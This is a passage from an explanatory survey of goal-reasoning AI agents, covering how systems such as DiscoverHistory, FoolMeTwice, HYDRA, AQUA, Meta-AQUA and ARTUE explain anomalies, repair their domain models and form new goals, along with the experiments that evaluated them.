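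The program develops the explanation it finally accepts from the candidate in which the soldier walked away. It sets the route to route 1 and places the departure between the third and fourth observations. This settles the order, so the 2 points for ambiguity are removed, but the depth rises from 2 to 4 and the total stays at 20. Event projection then adds two events in which the other patrol members see what the soldier is doing. Together these count as one more step, so the final cost is 10 + 5 + 6 = 21.

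The accepted explanation therefore has more than twice the cost of the lowest-cost first candidate. The program uses the costs of unfinished candidates to decide where to search next, but it can return only a candidate that has become plausible. Even then, there may be a lower-cost plausible explanation that it hasn't reached. Settling the order of occurrences can lower a candidate's cost, so a high-cost candidate may be one step away from a low-cost explanation when the search stops. For this reason, Molineaux and Aha say that their search doesn't guarantee the best result.

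### How accurate the explanations were

Because the patrol world was simulated, Molineaux and Aha could compare the explanations with what had happened. Three people moved around in this world, and a typical state contained about 400 facts. By the end of a run, DiscoverHistory's explanation usually included more than 100 actions and 400 events. The comparison program kept up to 10 or 30 explanations at once. Each condition had ten runs with the same initial state but different patrol behaviour.

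They measured precision, the share of the inferred events and actions that had really happened, and recall, the share of the real ones that the program had inferred. Since an explanation could contain blanks, they gave partial credit. If M is the total credit, TP the number of correct matches, FP the number of inferred occurrences that never happened and FN the number of real occurrences that the program missed, then

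partial precision = M / (TP + FP)

partial recall = M / (TP + FN).

The soldier's departure has six variables: who left, the destination, the route, the time, the origin and the activity it belonged to. The explanation left the destination and the activity open, so it would get 4/6 credit if the rest was correct. If the program had guessed the wrong destination, the departure wouldn't have matched at all and would have counted as both an invented action and a missed one, so it is safer to leave unknown details blank.

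DiscoverHistory was about as accurate as the program with 30 explanations at first, and became slightly more accurate over time. The 95% confidence interval for its average precision was entirely above the other program's from the 36th observation on, and the same was true of recall from the 63rd. It moved ahead of the program with ten explanations sooner, after 12 observations for precision and 42 for recall. When that program ran out of explanations that fitted, it kept returning its last one, which became less accurate as more things happened.

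The scoring favoured the comparison program. Molineaux and Aha scored the most accurate explanation each agent held, so a program with 30 explanations was judged by its best one, although a real agent wouldn't know which that was. DiscoverHistory held only one explanation. It was also far faster, taking 2.2 seconds per observation, compared with 45.2 and 176.1.

None of the programs achieved a recall far above 0.8, partly because some events and actions took place away from the robot, where it couldn't observe their effects. It might infer a few of them later, but Molineaux and Aha consider near-perfect recall highly unrealistic. Variables left blank also lower the score a little. The activity behind a soldier's departure never appears in the observations, so that variable stays blank and every such action loses a sixth of its credit.

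The experiment tested the whole program with a single set of weights, so it doesn't show how much the cost function contributed or whether a simple count of assumptions would have done as well. It also doesn't show how much the missing fifth of the history harms the robot's plans. If the robot never finds out that two soldiers exchanged a few words out of sight, for example, its plans may be just as good.

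### Uncertainty that matters and uncertainty that doesn't

In *Investigating the Solution Space for Online Iterative Explanation in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Task, Wilson and colleagues (2018), including Molineaux and Aha, studied the set of all explanations consistent with the observations at a given moment, rather than proposing another way to find one. They examined how this set changes as the agent acts, and distinguished important from unimportant uncertainty about the true history and state. They described the set first in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions, and then in a more intuitive framework based on sets of states.

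*Special issue on goal reasoning* (Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues, 2018) introduces the journal issue that contains the study. According to this introduction, the study mainly proves that an agent doesn't need to know the true explanation, but that narrowing down the possible ones can lead it to more reasonable actions.

In the door example, a colleague may have opened the window once, or opened it, shut it and opened it again, and so on. There are infinitely many such histories, but the window is now either open or shut. In a deterministic domain model, what happens next depends only on the current state and future actions. For planning, the robot therefore gains nothing by finding out how often the colleague opened or shut the window, but it gains a lot by finding out whether the window is open now, because that determines whether the door will stay open.

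Uncertainty about which explanation is correct matters only if the explanations call for different actions. If digging is the right response to both a shallow pit and a deep one, a rover doesn't need to know which it is in, but it does need to rule out an empty battery. None of the five terms in DiscoverHistory's cost function measures whether explanations call for different actions. A pit and an empty battery could have the same cost, and the program would return whichever it reached first.

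An agent that kept a list of every state it might be in could discard the histories without predicting any worse, but in most realistic worlds there are too many of these states to list.

For some of the tasks on Leake's list, the agent needs the history itself. For example, the robot may have to find out which of two colleagues keeps opening the window, even though the door and the window end up in the same state either way.

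## When no known event explains the observation

A rover in a sand pit can explain why it isn't moving because its domain model includes pits that stop rovers. If the modeller had left them out, DiscoverHistory would find no explanation. DHAgent starts a new history after such a failure, so it learns nothing from the failure. In 2014, Molineaux and Aha presented FoolMeTwice, an extension of ARTUE that treats an explanation failure as evidence that its domain model lacks an event.

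If the model contains every event, all observations are accurate and the search tries every possible history, then the search will find a plausible history, because the true history, which produced the observations, is among those it tries. If it finds none, at least one of these assumptions is false. FoolMeTwice always concludes that the model is missing an event.

### Patching the history

In MudWorld, one of the simulated worlds that Molineaux and Aha used for testing, a robot crosses a 6 × 6 grid in which some locations are muddy. Mud halves the robot's speed until it leaves the muddy location, but the robot's domain model doesn't include this event.

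Suppose the robot represents its speed with the proposition p, "the robot is slow". Proposition p is false at one observation, o, and true at the next, o′. No ordinary refinement can remove this inconsistency. The model has no event that makes the robot slow, the program can't remove observations, and a different assumption about the initial state wouldn't help because the robot observed its normal speed at o.

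The extended DiscoverHistory can therefore insert a patch between o and o′. This is an artificial event eₚ with

preconditions(eₚ) = {¬p}

effects(eₚ) = {p}.

The patch affects only p, so it can't create another inconsistency. The program still counts the original inconsistency as unresolved, so a patched history never becomes plausible.

If patches carried the same penalty as other changes, the program could use them to explain away any anomaly. It therefore assigns a penalty of 10 to a patch and 1 to an ordinary refinement, on the grounds that a known event is more plausible than an unknown one. The agent adopts the history with the lowest total penalty among those in which it has resolved or patched every inconsistency. It would choose a history with nine ordinary refinements over one with a single patch, but not a history with eleven.

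The position of the patch in the history with the lowest penalty shows roughly when the unknown event happened, and further evidence can change the agent's view of what the event affected. For example, the robot whose door keeps shutting might have a model that includes draughts but nothing that opens windows. After one closing, patching the door has the lowest penalty, 10, since adding a draught and patching the window would total 11. After two closings, patching the door twice totals 20, while adding two draughts and patching the window once totals 12. The agent would then correctly conclude that the unknown event had affected the window.

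### Learning what triggers the event

The agent needs to know the event's preconditions to predict it in future. For each patch, it collects all the states it believes held between o and o′, any of which may have triggered the event. It treats every other state in its histories as one that did not trigger it. FOIL-PS, a learning program adapted from one Quinlan published in 1990, starts with the condition ¬p and adds conditions one at a time. It looks for a combination that holds in at least one state from each collection and in none of the other states. If no single combination covers every patch, it finds several, and each becomes a separate event. In MudWorld, the ideal preconditions would be that the robot is not yet slow, that it is at some location, and that this location is muddy.

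The learned conditions can be too narrow. Molineaux and Aha illustrate the method with the novel *The Princess Bride*, in which a character called Buttercup sinks into sand. The event in their example applies to any sandy location but only to Buttercup, so the agent wouldn't expect anyone else to sink.

FoolMeTwice adds the new event to its domain model and uses it for both planning and explanation. If it later has to patch the same effect again, it discards all the events it has learned for that effect and relearns them with the latest case included. If a learned event makes a false prediction, DiscoverHistory can abandon the event for a penalty of 5. This is lower than the penalty for a patch, so the agent won't invent a second unknown event to cancel the first. It is higher than the penalty for an ordinary refinement, so the agent doesn't abandon learned events too readily.

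Learning from a surprise is easier when the cause is visible. Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe an example in the workshop volume *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013). Their simulated driver, developed mostly between 2004 and 2006, skidded on ice and stopped following its route until it had regained control. It then compared the skid with situations where it had kept control, identified the ice as the new element and added it to its list of road hazards. The next time, it drove around the ice. The robot in MudWorld can't see mud, so it has to infer where the mud was from indirect signs.

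### Testing FoolMeTwice

Molineaux and Aha tested the agent in two worlds, each with one event missing from its model.

| World | Hidden fact | Observable sign | Missing event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MudWorld | A location is muddy | A signal in adjacent locations | Entering mud halves the robot's speed |
| Satellites | An object is too bright for the lens | Lens flare during calibration | Photographing the object breaks the lens |

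For each world, they randomly generated 50 training scenarios and 25 test scenarios. In each of ten replications, they measured how much simulated time the agent needed for all the test scenarios, before and after training on five scenarios. They compared the agent with a version that didn't learn and a version that had the complete model from the start.

In both worlds, FoolMeTwice achieved a gain of more than 90% with respect to optimal performance, which presumably means that it closed more than 90% of the performance gap between the incomplete and complete models. For example, if the test scenarios took 200 time units with the incomplete model and 150 with the complete one, the trained agent would need less than 155. A single training scenario was enough for a statistically significant improvement.

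The value of knowing about the event depends on the world. In Satellites, turning a satellite takes 1 time unit and repairing a lens takes 10, so avoiding one broken lens saves as much time as ten turns take. In MudWorld, each muddy location delays the robot by roughly the time of one step, and any detour on a grid adds at least two steps. The robot therefore saves time mainly by choosing the least muddy of several equally short routes. A two-step detour saves time only if it avoids at least three muddy locations.

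The experiment measured the time the agent needed, not whether the events it learned were correct. Molineaux and Aha chose this measure because different models can predict the same phenomena, and they note that even an inaccurate model may improve an agent's plans. Explanation failures tended to become rarer with training, but the computing time needed to act in Satellites rose at first because some early learned events were inefficient to compute. Both worlds were deterministic and had no other agents, so the results may not carry over to worlds with other agents or with events that happen only sometimes.

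### When the agent draws the wrong conclusion

Molineaux and Aha concede that FoolMeTwice can conclude that the model is at fault when the search has only reached a limit, such as its maximum of 50 refinements. The agent will then learn an event that doesn't exist, and may plan around it until an observation contradicts it. The weight given to patches can cause the same error even when the search stays within its limits. If the true explanation needs eleven ordinary refinements, the program will choose a history with one patch instead.

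The agent can also accept a wrong explanation that hides the gap in its model. Suppose the robot can't observe its battery charge, but its model includes an event in which a low battery slows it down. When it enters mud, it can explain its loss of speed by assuming a low battery, so it needs no patch and learns nothing about mud. It may also adopt the useless goal of recharging. It can discover the mistake if it speeds up again after leaving the mud, because a low battery wouldn't explain that.

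A higher penalty for patches makes the agent less likely to invent events, but more willing to accept a far-fetched explanation that uses only known ones, so it is hard to reduce both errors at once. A faulty sensor could also lead the agent to invent an event, for example by falsely reporting a low speed.

### Repairing numbers in the model

DiscoverHistory either finds a plausible explanation or fails, which suits true-or-false facts better than measurements. If a ball lands slightly short of its predicted position, the cause may be a rounding error rather than an unknown event. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, therefore measured how far observations diverged from predictions. Their team included Klenk, who had worked on DiscoverHistory, and de Kleer. Their agent calculates

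C = Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖S(τ)ᵢ − S(π, D)ᵢ‖,

where S(τ)ᵢ is the i-th observed state and S(π, D)ᵢ is the state that the domain model D predicts at that point in the plan π. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight to limit the effect of sensor noise. If C exceeds a threshold, the agent searches for changes to the numbers in its model that would make the predictions fit.

They tested this on CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. After they changed the pole's length together with either gravity or the cart's mass, the agent recovered optimal performance in about 20 attempts. But their two example repairs each change only one number, while both tests had changed two, so a model can apparently predict well enough to control the cart without being correct.

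Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) built the method into a larger system called HYDRA, described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. In a three-dimensional version of CartPole, they made the cart ten times heavier, and HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum. HYDRA then tried adding fixed amounts to the numbers in its model and simulated its plan with each change. Raising the cart's mass from 1 to 10 reduced the divergence to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. HYDRA returned to nearly perfect performance in as few as six attempts, while a neural network that had to relearn the task by trial and error was still at about 40% after 300.

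HYDRA's first repair was sometimes wrong because one attempt didn't always provide enough evidence, but it could correct the mistake after later attempts. When Mohan and colleagues allowed it to change only one number at a time, its search for a repair for the heavier cart took 1.34 seconds instead of 19. This shortcut relies on the assumption that a change in the world has a single root cause.

Mohan and colleagues describe the 2012 work on DiscoverHistory as closer to handling partial observability than to repairing a model. That is fair, since DiscoverHistory only fills in what the agent couldn't see. FoolMeTwice does repair its model, and it can add an entire event, which Mohan and colleagues left to future work. HYDRA can change only numbers that the modeller has selected in advance. It could learn that mud slows the robot down only if its model already included a number for the robot's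 speed in mud.

A new kind of event can also be hard for HYDRA to notice. In a version of the game Angry Birds, Mohan and colleagues introduced a storm that pushed the birds. One of HYDRA's monitors compares the reward for each shot with the expected reward. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, this monitor scored 0.528 at detecting the storm, compared with 0.909 when gravity stopped affecting the birds.

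HYDRA does have an advantage when the world changes, because FoolMeTwice learns as if the missing event had always been possible. If mud started slowing robots only today, yesterday's full-speed crossings would count as states that didn't trigger the event, so FOIL-PS would reject the correct conditions.

An agent may also need to repair a model that someone has found to be wrong in a more general way. Earlier formal work on model repair specified the requirements as a finite list of plans that should or shouldn't work. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (2026), Sheng and Bercher proposed using temporal logic instead, so that one requirement can cover infinitely many plans.

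### Learning new events since 2025

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) returned to learning entire events, including ones with delayed or uncertain effects. Its robot knows what its own actions do but has to learn, for example, that a jug under a running tap fills with water. The robot divides its experience into segments that each end in a change, then groups segments in which the same facts changed. For each group, a language model proposes conditions for the change, and a statistical score favours simple ones that fit the data. Without the language model, the number of possible conditions sometimes reached 2⁵⁰.

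In five simulated environments, the robot learned between one and four such processes in at most three rounds of practice. It then solved nearly all the test tasks in three environments and over 80% in the other two. Some failures occurred because the robot had learned that water spills when no jug is under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full. Liang and colleagues removed two restrictions of FoolMeTwice, which can learn only events that are immediate and certain. But their robot gets its facts from camera images, so it doesn't reconstruct a hidden history as FoolMeTwice does.

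FoolMeTwice also has to describe every new event in its existing vocabulary. If its model had no proposition for mud, it couldn't learn the right condition. Liang and colleagues' robot can add propositions that a language model suggests. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent uses new observations to revise both its vocabulary and its executable model of the world.

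An agent can also test a proposed addition before relying on it. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a robot looks for missing knowledge when it cannot find a way to reach a goal using its current model. It may hypothesise an unknown effect of an action, then make a plan that works towards the goal and tests the hypothesis. A model that interprets images confirms or rejects the hypothesis, and the robot updates its domain model. FoolMeTwice adopts a learned event without such a test and revises it only after a later failure. However, a robot that looks for gaps in its knowledge only when a goal seems unreachable would miss the gap in MudWorld, where mud slows the robot but does not stop it from reaching its destination.

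## How an explanation leads to a new goal

A rover that infers that there is a sand pit still has to decide how to respond. It could dig, warn other rovers or give up the delivery, and the explanation alone doesn't determine which it should do. DHAgent didn't have to make this choice in the 2012 experiments because it kept the tasks it had received at the start. An agent that sets its own goals needs a way to choose a new goal based on its explanation of what happened.

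Michael Cox, a researcher who builds agents that monitor their own reasoning, proposed that the new goal be to remove the cause of the anomaly. ARTUE instead uses rules, written by its designers, that assign goals to situations. Both methods depend on an explanation but use different parts of it.

### Removing the cause

Cox illustrates his proposal in the workshop volume of Aha and colleagues with a mother whose normally quiet baby starts to cry in public. She knows that babies cry when they are hungry and when their nappies are dirty. She checks the nappy, finds it clean and concludes that the baby is hungry. Her explanation is

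hungry(baby) → cry(baby),

and her new goal is the negation of the left-hand side, ¬hungry(baby). She gets a bottle from her bag and feeds the baby. If she had taken the anomaly itself as her target, the goal would have been ¬cry(baby), and a toy might have achieved that for a few minutes.

Cox and his colleagues built a simulation that shows the difference. An agent builds houses out of blocks while a hidden arsonist sets blocks on fire. The agent can put out fires and can also find and catch the arsonist. One version of the agent learned from examples which goal suits which state, so when it saw a burning block, it adopted the goal of putting out the fire. Another version looked for an explanation of the fire.

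The explanation an agent finds, and so the goal it forms, depends on the question it asks. If it asks how a fire started, the explanation is heat, fuel and oxygen, and removing the oxygen only puts out that fire. If it asks why the fire started, the explanation may be an arsonist, and catching the arsonist also prevents later fires. In a simulation of 1,000 time steps, the explaining agent did 245.4% better than an agent that never formed new goals. An agent that had learned from examples, and only fought fires, did 54.2% better than the same baseline, or a little under half as well as the explaining agent. The explaining agent had an advantage in this simulation because one person had set all the fires. Finding an arsonist would not have been possible if the fires had been unrelated accidents.

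Most explanations contain more than one cause. Cox imagines a logistics company whose planes have stopped being unloaded at one airport. No workers are there because they are on strike, and they are on strike because the pay is low and they believe that working conditions are bad. The company could negate any link in this chain:

- It could raise the pay.
- It could improve the conditions.
- It could persuade the workers that the conditions are fine, which might mean misinforming them.
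- It could bring in strikebreakers, so that there are workers at the airport again.

Each of these goals removes a cause, but the rule gives no way to choose among them. Cox considers comparing their costs and benefits, but insists that the agent must do this without planning for each goal, because planning is supposed to come after choosing a goal. It's hard to see how an agent could estimate the cost of improving working conditions without some idea of how to improve them. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) gives this difficulty as one reason to leave the choice of goals entirely to a planner.

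Cox prefers the narrower question of why the workers have chosen to stop now, when they unloaded planes for the same pay last month. Pay can't explain that, because it hasn't changed. The company should then ask whether conditions have become worse or only the workers' opinion of them has. This resembles Leake's view that an explanation of an anomaly must show why the explainer expected something else. However, the cause that changed isn't always the best one to remove. A pay rise might end the strike more cheaply than a new cargo hall, even though pay hadn't changed before the strike.

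### Stored patterns of explanation

An agent has to find a cause before it can remove it. DiscoverHistory assembles each explanation from single events, but Cox's agents retrieve ready-made causal structures called explanation patterns, an idea from Roger Schank. SWALE, the program that explained a racehorse's death, worked in a similar way. *AQUA* (Ram 1993) describes in detail how such patterns work in a program that reads newspaper stories about terrorism and tries to explain people's actions.

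A pattern in AQUA is a graph with four components:

- The facts that must be known before the pattern can apply. One of them, the "explains" node, is the action that needs explaining.
- The premises, which the pattern asserts without explaining them further.
- Intermediate states and decisions that connect the premises to the action.
- The causal links between all of these.

One of AQUA's patterns explains suicide bombings by religious fanatics. The bombing is the action to explain, and strong religious zeal is the premise. In between, the zeal leads the attacker to value destroying the target above staying alive. The attacker then decides to go ahead, knowing that the bombing will destroy the target and that they will die.

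AQUA looks up patterns by the type of anomaly, the type of situation and the stereotype the person fits. It keeps those whose "explains" node matches the action, and a pattern applies only if AQUA's beliefs also include the other facts the pattern requires. The result is only a hypothesis. AQUA turns every premise it can't yet confirm into a question and keeps the question in memory until something it reads answers it. When it has confirmed all the premises of one hypothesis, it accepts that hypothesis and rejects the competing ones.

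Ram's main example is a 1985 news report about a 16-year-old in Lebanon whom Israeli troops captured shortly before he was to carry out a car bombing. A reader who applies the fanatic pattern asks whether the boy was a religious fanatic. He said he came from a secular family and spent his free time riding a motorcycle and playing pinball. He had agreed to the mission because a group was blackmailing him with threats against his parents. The familiar pattern therefore doesn't explain his actions, and the reader has new questions, such as what family relations are like in Lebanon.

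AQUA can't act on the world, so all its goals are things to find out, which Ram calls knowledge goals. An agent with a body can use them too. The mother who checked the nappy was pursuing one, and she needed the answer before she could choose between a clean nappy and a bottle.

Ram states three assumptions behind the use of stored patterns. Retrieving a large structure must take less computation than building one from small rules. The stored structures must be better than most of what a search would produce, because they record how causes have actually been connected. The world must also be regular enough for old explanations to fit new cases. AQUA's memory held about 700 concepts but only about 30 patterns, and Ram notes that these patterns limited the stories it could handle. DiscoverHistory can combine known events into a new history, but this requires a much longer search.

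Meta-AQUA, by Cox and Ram, is a related program that also explains failures in its own reasoning. When a story contradicts its expectations, the cause may be a new situation, wrong background knowledge, or a failure to retrieve the right knowledge from memory. Cox and his colleagues later connected Meta-AQUA to an agent so that it explained the agent's observations instead of stories.

### A mine in the shipping lane

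*Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) uses Meta-AQUA in this way to control a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. Clearing a whole harbour takes too long, so navies usually establish a safe lane for ships, called a Q-route. The vehicle has information that two areas of the lane, GA1 and GA2, contain mines. Its goals are to clear GA1, clear GA2 and return home. Any mine it finds elsewhere is an anomaly.

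The designers gave Meta-AQUA a pattern for such mines.

| Part of the pattern | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation to explain | The vehicle detects a mine |
| Other fact required | The vehicle is at the location in question |
| Premises | An enemy exists, an enemy submarine was at this location, and it laid mines there |

To form a goal, the agent works backwards through the premises until it reaches those it can do something about. A function then returns the goal of eliminating each actor or object in those premises. In the mine example, the actor is the enemy submarine, so the new goal is to apprehend it.

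In their step-by-step example, however, Kondrakunta and colleagues arrive at a different goal. On its way to GA1, the vehicle detects a mine at a waypoint outside the lane. Meta-AQUA tries to match the pattern but fails, because the pattern requires the mine to be in the lane. The agent leaves its goals unchanged and continues with its plan. Later, between GA1 and GA2, it detects a mine at location e, which is inside the lane. This time the pattern matches. The agent records the root cause as

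mine-at(location-e) ∧ in-qroute(location-e)

and adopts the goal ¬mine-at(location-e). It adds this to its list, makes a plan to clear the mine and switches to that plan.

Both goals aim to remove a cause, but at different points in the causal chain. Clearing the mine protects the next ship, while stopping the submarine prevents more mines. A small mine-clearing vehicle can only clear the mine and would have to pass the other goal to someone else. In the step-by-step example, the root cause is little more than the observation. The agent would have formed the same goal without considering a submarine, so the pattern served mainly to identify which mines matter.

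An explanation can also show when a goal has lost its purpose. The vehicle clears the mine because ships will use the lane, so if the navy moves the lane, the vehicle no longer needs to clear the mine. Kondrakunta and colleagues propose adding monitors for such changes. They also suggest that an unusually large number of unexpected mines should prompt a broader goal, such as surveying the whole stretch between GA1 and GA2. The current agent forms a separate goal for each mine.

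### ARTUE's rules

ARTUE searches for the cause of an anomaly and chooses a response in separate steps. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes how it generated explanations before DiscoverHistory existed. When its observations differed from its expectations, it used an assumption-based truth maintenance system of the kind de Kleer designed. According to Kondrakunta and colleagues, this method identified plausible worlds consistent with the agent's observations.

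Suppose that ARTUE controls a warship and a friendly vessel nearby suddenly takes damage, though the agent has seen no enemy. It might explain the damage by assuming either that a submarine is hiding in the area or that the vessel struck a mine. If the agent knows that the area has just been swept for mines, it can rule out the mine. That leaves the submarine, which ARTUE adds to its beliefs. ARTUE ends up with a set of beliefs about the situation, whereas DiscoverHistory also produces a dated history of how the situation came about.

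Next, ARTUE consults its rules, called principles. Each principle describes a situation, the goal the agent should adopt in it, and the goal's intensity, which is a fixed level of importance that the designers set in advance. For example, one principle might be that if a hostile submarine is nearby, the agent should adopt the goal of destroying it, with high intensity. The agent compares the new goal with those it already has, chooses one and passes it to SHOP2, the planning program that DHAgent also uses. SHOP2 works with tasks rather than goals, so the designers also have to supply a task for every goal that ARTUE might adopt.

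The agent's designers tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator from the University of Southern California. *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) reports that navy officers use the simulator for training. Trainees direct ships, planes and helicopters against submarines. McKenney and Ruml summarise the three scenarios from the 2010 evaluation.

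| Scenario | Original goal | Unexpected event | Goal that becomes appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Identify nearby ships | A hidden submarine attacks | Identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | Carry cargo between two points | Lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises | Take shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship |
| SubHunt | Find and destroy a submarine | The submarine lays mines | Sweep the mines |

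Molineaux and colleagues compared ARTUE with a planner that planned only once and with a replanner. They found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components, including explanation and goal management, contributed to the result. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) repeated the comparison in two simulations. ARTUE again did better than both, including in scenarios that offered opportunities outside its current mission.

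The additional simulation was Battle of Survival, a strategy game in which players collect resources and fight. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) describes its three scenarios. In the first, there may be a titanium deposit that is easier to reach than the one the agent knows about. In the second, the agent escorts a harvesting vehicle past enemies it can't see until they attack, when it's too late to deploy defences. In the third, the agent explores a map on which some places turn out to be unreachable, so it should abandon some of its goals. The agent with goal reasoning did better in all three.

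These results partly reflect the competitors' inability to adopt new goals. A replanner with the goal of delivering cargo will find a new route around a storm, but it won't rescue anyone from a sinking ship, however well it plans, because no delivery requires a rescue. ARTUE had a principle that made rescue a goal in that situation. The scenarios therefore show that an agent benefits from being able to adopt goals outside its original mission. They are weaker evidence about where such goals should come from, since experts had written ARTUE's principles for these environments.

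Cox objects to all rules of this kind because, even if designers could list every goal and every condition for adopting it, a change in the environment, such as new technology, could create a situation that no rule covers. He argues that an agent could instead work out a goal from first principles by explaining the causes of a new problem. The objection has some force, but it also applies to his own method as the mine-clearing agent uses it, because Kondrakunta and colleagues wrote the explanation patterns by hand. That agent can therefore remove only causes that its designers foresaw.

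### Learning the rules from an expert

Powell and colleagues tried to reduce hand-written knowledge with T-ARTUE, a version of ARTUE that learns its goals from an expert. After each anomaly, it stores a case consisting of the state, the anomaly, the explanation, the right goal and its intensity. When it encounters a new anomaly, it retrieves the most similar case and adopts that case's goal. The less similar the case is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to ask the expert instead.

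At first, similarity between cases is a poor guide to choosing a goal, because a case contains between 40 and 70 facts and typically only one to five of them matter for the choice. When T-ARTUE first sees signs of a storm, it may learn to take shelter if there are storm signs and a helicopter is at a particular position. Once it has at least three cases with the same goal, it looks for facts that they share and proposes a general rule, such as "if there are storm signs, shelter ship 1", which the expert can accept or reject. After a run, the expert can also correct particular choices, for example if the agent went back to delivering cargo while another ship was asking for help.

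In tests on the Iceberg and SubHunt scenarios, T-ARTUE trained for 30 runs in each of ten repetitions. It was judged by how close it came to ARTUE, which used expert-written principles.

| Scenario | Runs needed to reach and keep 90% of ARTUE's performance | Average number of questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| SubHunt | 5 | 26.9 |
| Iceberg | 15 | 11.2 |

In Iceberg, the agent asked nine out of ten of its questions in the first ten runs. When the expert pointed out only some of its mistakes, the agent took longer to learn but reached much the same level. When the expert pointed out none, the agent could fail catastrophically, because it sometimes made a wrong assumption early that it never discovered through its own questions. The expert in these tests was a program that always had the right answer, so a human might have taught the agent less well.

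Not every rule needs an abductive explanation. An agent can see the signs of a storm, so it can apply the storm rule without inferring anything. But the ship can observe a submarine's attack and not the submarine itself, so a rule about submarines has no effect until the agent infers that one is there.

### Which surprises deserve a goal

An agent in a complicated environment will meet many anomalies, and most of them don't matter. Kondrakunta and colleagues give the example of unexpected loud music, which is a problem for a roommate preparing for an exam but not for one doing laundry. The music and its cause are the same in both cases, so explaining the music isn't enough to decide whether to respond.

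They therefore define a problem as an anomaly that meets further conditions. Let d be the unexpected fact, g a goal that the agent already has, and ω the root cause of d. Then d is a problem if

1. d is true in the observed state but not in the expected state
2. d restricts g, which means that no plan can achieve g without eliminating d
3. an explanation derives d from ω
4. ω was not itself one of the agent's goals.

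For the student, d is the music, g is being ready for the exam, and ω might be thoughtless neighbours. If she had wanted the neighbours to hold a party tonight, condition 4 would exclude d, because the music would follow from something she intended. For the roommate with the laundry, condition 2 fails, because clothes get just as clean with music playing.

The test requires the explanation to contain a complete derivation from a root cause to the anomaly, not just a statement that some cause must exist. This suits an agent that aims to remove the root cause, but it also means that a danger the agent can't explain doesn't count as a problem, however much it interferes with the agent's goals. FoolMeTwice treats a failure to find an explanation as evidence that its model is incomplete, whereas the mine-clearing agent treats the lack of a matching pattern as a sign that nothing is wrong.

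Condition 2 is also very strict. If the student could study in the library, a plan exists that leaves the music alone, so the music doesn't count as a problem, even if the library is an hour away. A less rigid test would measure how much more time or effort the best remaining plan takes. A measure of importance is planned, but it is meant for ranking problems that the agent has already recognised.

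Taken literally, the test would exclude even the mine at location e. The vehicle's listed goals are to clear GA1, clear GA2 and go home, and it could achieve all three and leave the mine in place, just as it passed the mine outside the lane. The mine endangers the ships, so the agent would need "the ships cross safely" among its goals for condition 2 to apply. In practice, the program relies on matching a stored pattern instead of searching for plans to check this condition, and the designers had written the relevance of the lane into the pattern.

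Another difficulty is that the test covers only whether the anomaly itself restricts a goal, not whether its cause does. In one of the worlds for FoolMeTwice, a lens flare during calibration indicated that an object was bright enough to break a satellite's lens. The flare itself prevents nothing, but an agent that dismissed it as harmless would miss the warning.

Other agents decide at a different stage or by a different standard. ARTUE explains every anomaly and then applies the principles to determine whether a response is necessary, so it would explain the lens flare but also spend effort explaining many trivial surprises. Kondrakunta and colleagues also mention game-playing agents that ignore anomalies while their current plan keeps earning points. This takes little effort, but it requires a running score, and the agent may react too late to a danger that hasn't yet affected that score.

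### What selectiveness gains

Kondrakunta and colleagues compared three agents to find out whether being selective helps. A baseline agent ignored all anomalies, an eager agent responded to all of them, and a selective agent responded only to those it recognised as problems. In the harbour, six ships set off along the lane 0 to 2 simulated seconds after the vehicle started work, and the score was the number of ships that crossed safely.

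Without a head start, few ships survived with any of the agents. With a half-second head start, the selective agent cleared GA1 and some of the mines elsewhere in the lane, while the eager agent only got as far as GA1 because it spent part of its time on mines outside the lane. The two did almost equally well when there were few mines, but at medium and high densities the selective agent saved two more ships out of six. With 1.5 seconds, all three agents finished everything they intended to do, so more time made no difference. Selectiveness therefore helped when the agent had too little time to deal with everything.

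Money plays the same part in their other test, in which the agent runs an institution and introduces policies that employees may oppose. Each disagreement has a random intensity between 1 and 100, and the agent treats it as a problem from 35 upwards. A policy that nobody opposes adds 5 points to the institution's reputation. Settling a disagreement costs money but leaves the reputation unchanged. Ignoring one of intensity I costs I/100 points if I is below 35, and otherwise

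(n + 2) × I / 100, where n is (I − 35)/5 rounded to a whole number.

An ignored disagreement of intensity 34 therefore subtracts 0.34 points, and one of intensity 100 subtracts 15. The baseline agent had a negative reputation after 50 policies. The eager agent was slightly ahead of the selective one between about 50 and 120 policies. At 140 policies, it ran out of money and its reputation began to fall, while the selective agent still had money.

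This confirms that an agent with a limited budget should use it on what matters most, but it provides little evidence about the formal test for a problem. The agent's threshold of 35 is exactly where the scoring formula becomes harsher, so the designers had in effect told the agent which disagreements to settle. An agent that had to discover the threshold, or derive it from its goals, would face a harder task.

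### What the explanation must supply

An agent that forms goals by negating causes needs a cause it can act on, and a true explanation may not contain one. If a rover is stuck because there is a pit at L0, negating that cause gives the goal "no pit at L0", but the rover can't fill in a pit. It has to find another part of the explanation to negate, in this case that it is in the pit. A satellite that has leaked all its fuel may be unable to act on any part of the explanation.

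The cause also has to persist or be likely to recur. If a colleague opened a window and a draught then shut the door, nobody can undo the opening, but the agent can close the window, which is still open, or ask the colleague not to open it again. The agent could not derive either goal from an explanation that recorded only the draught.

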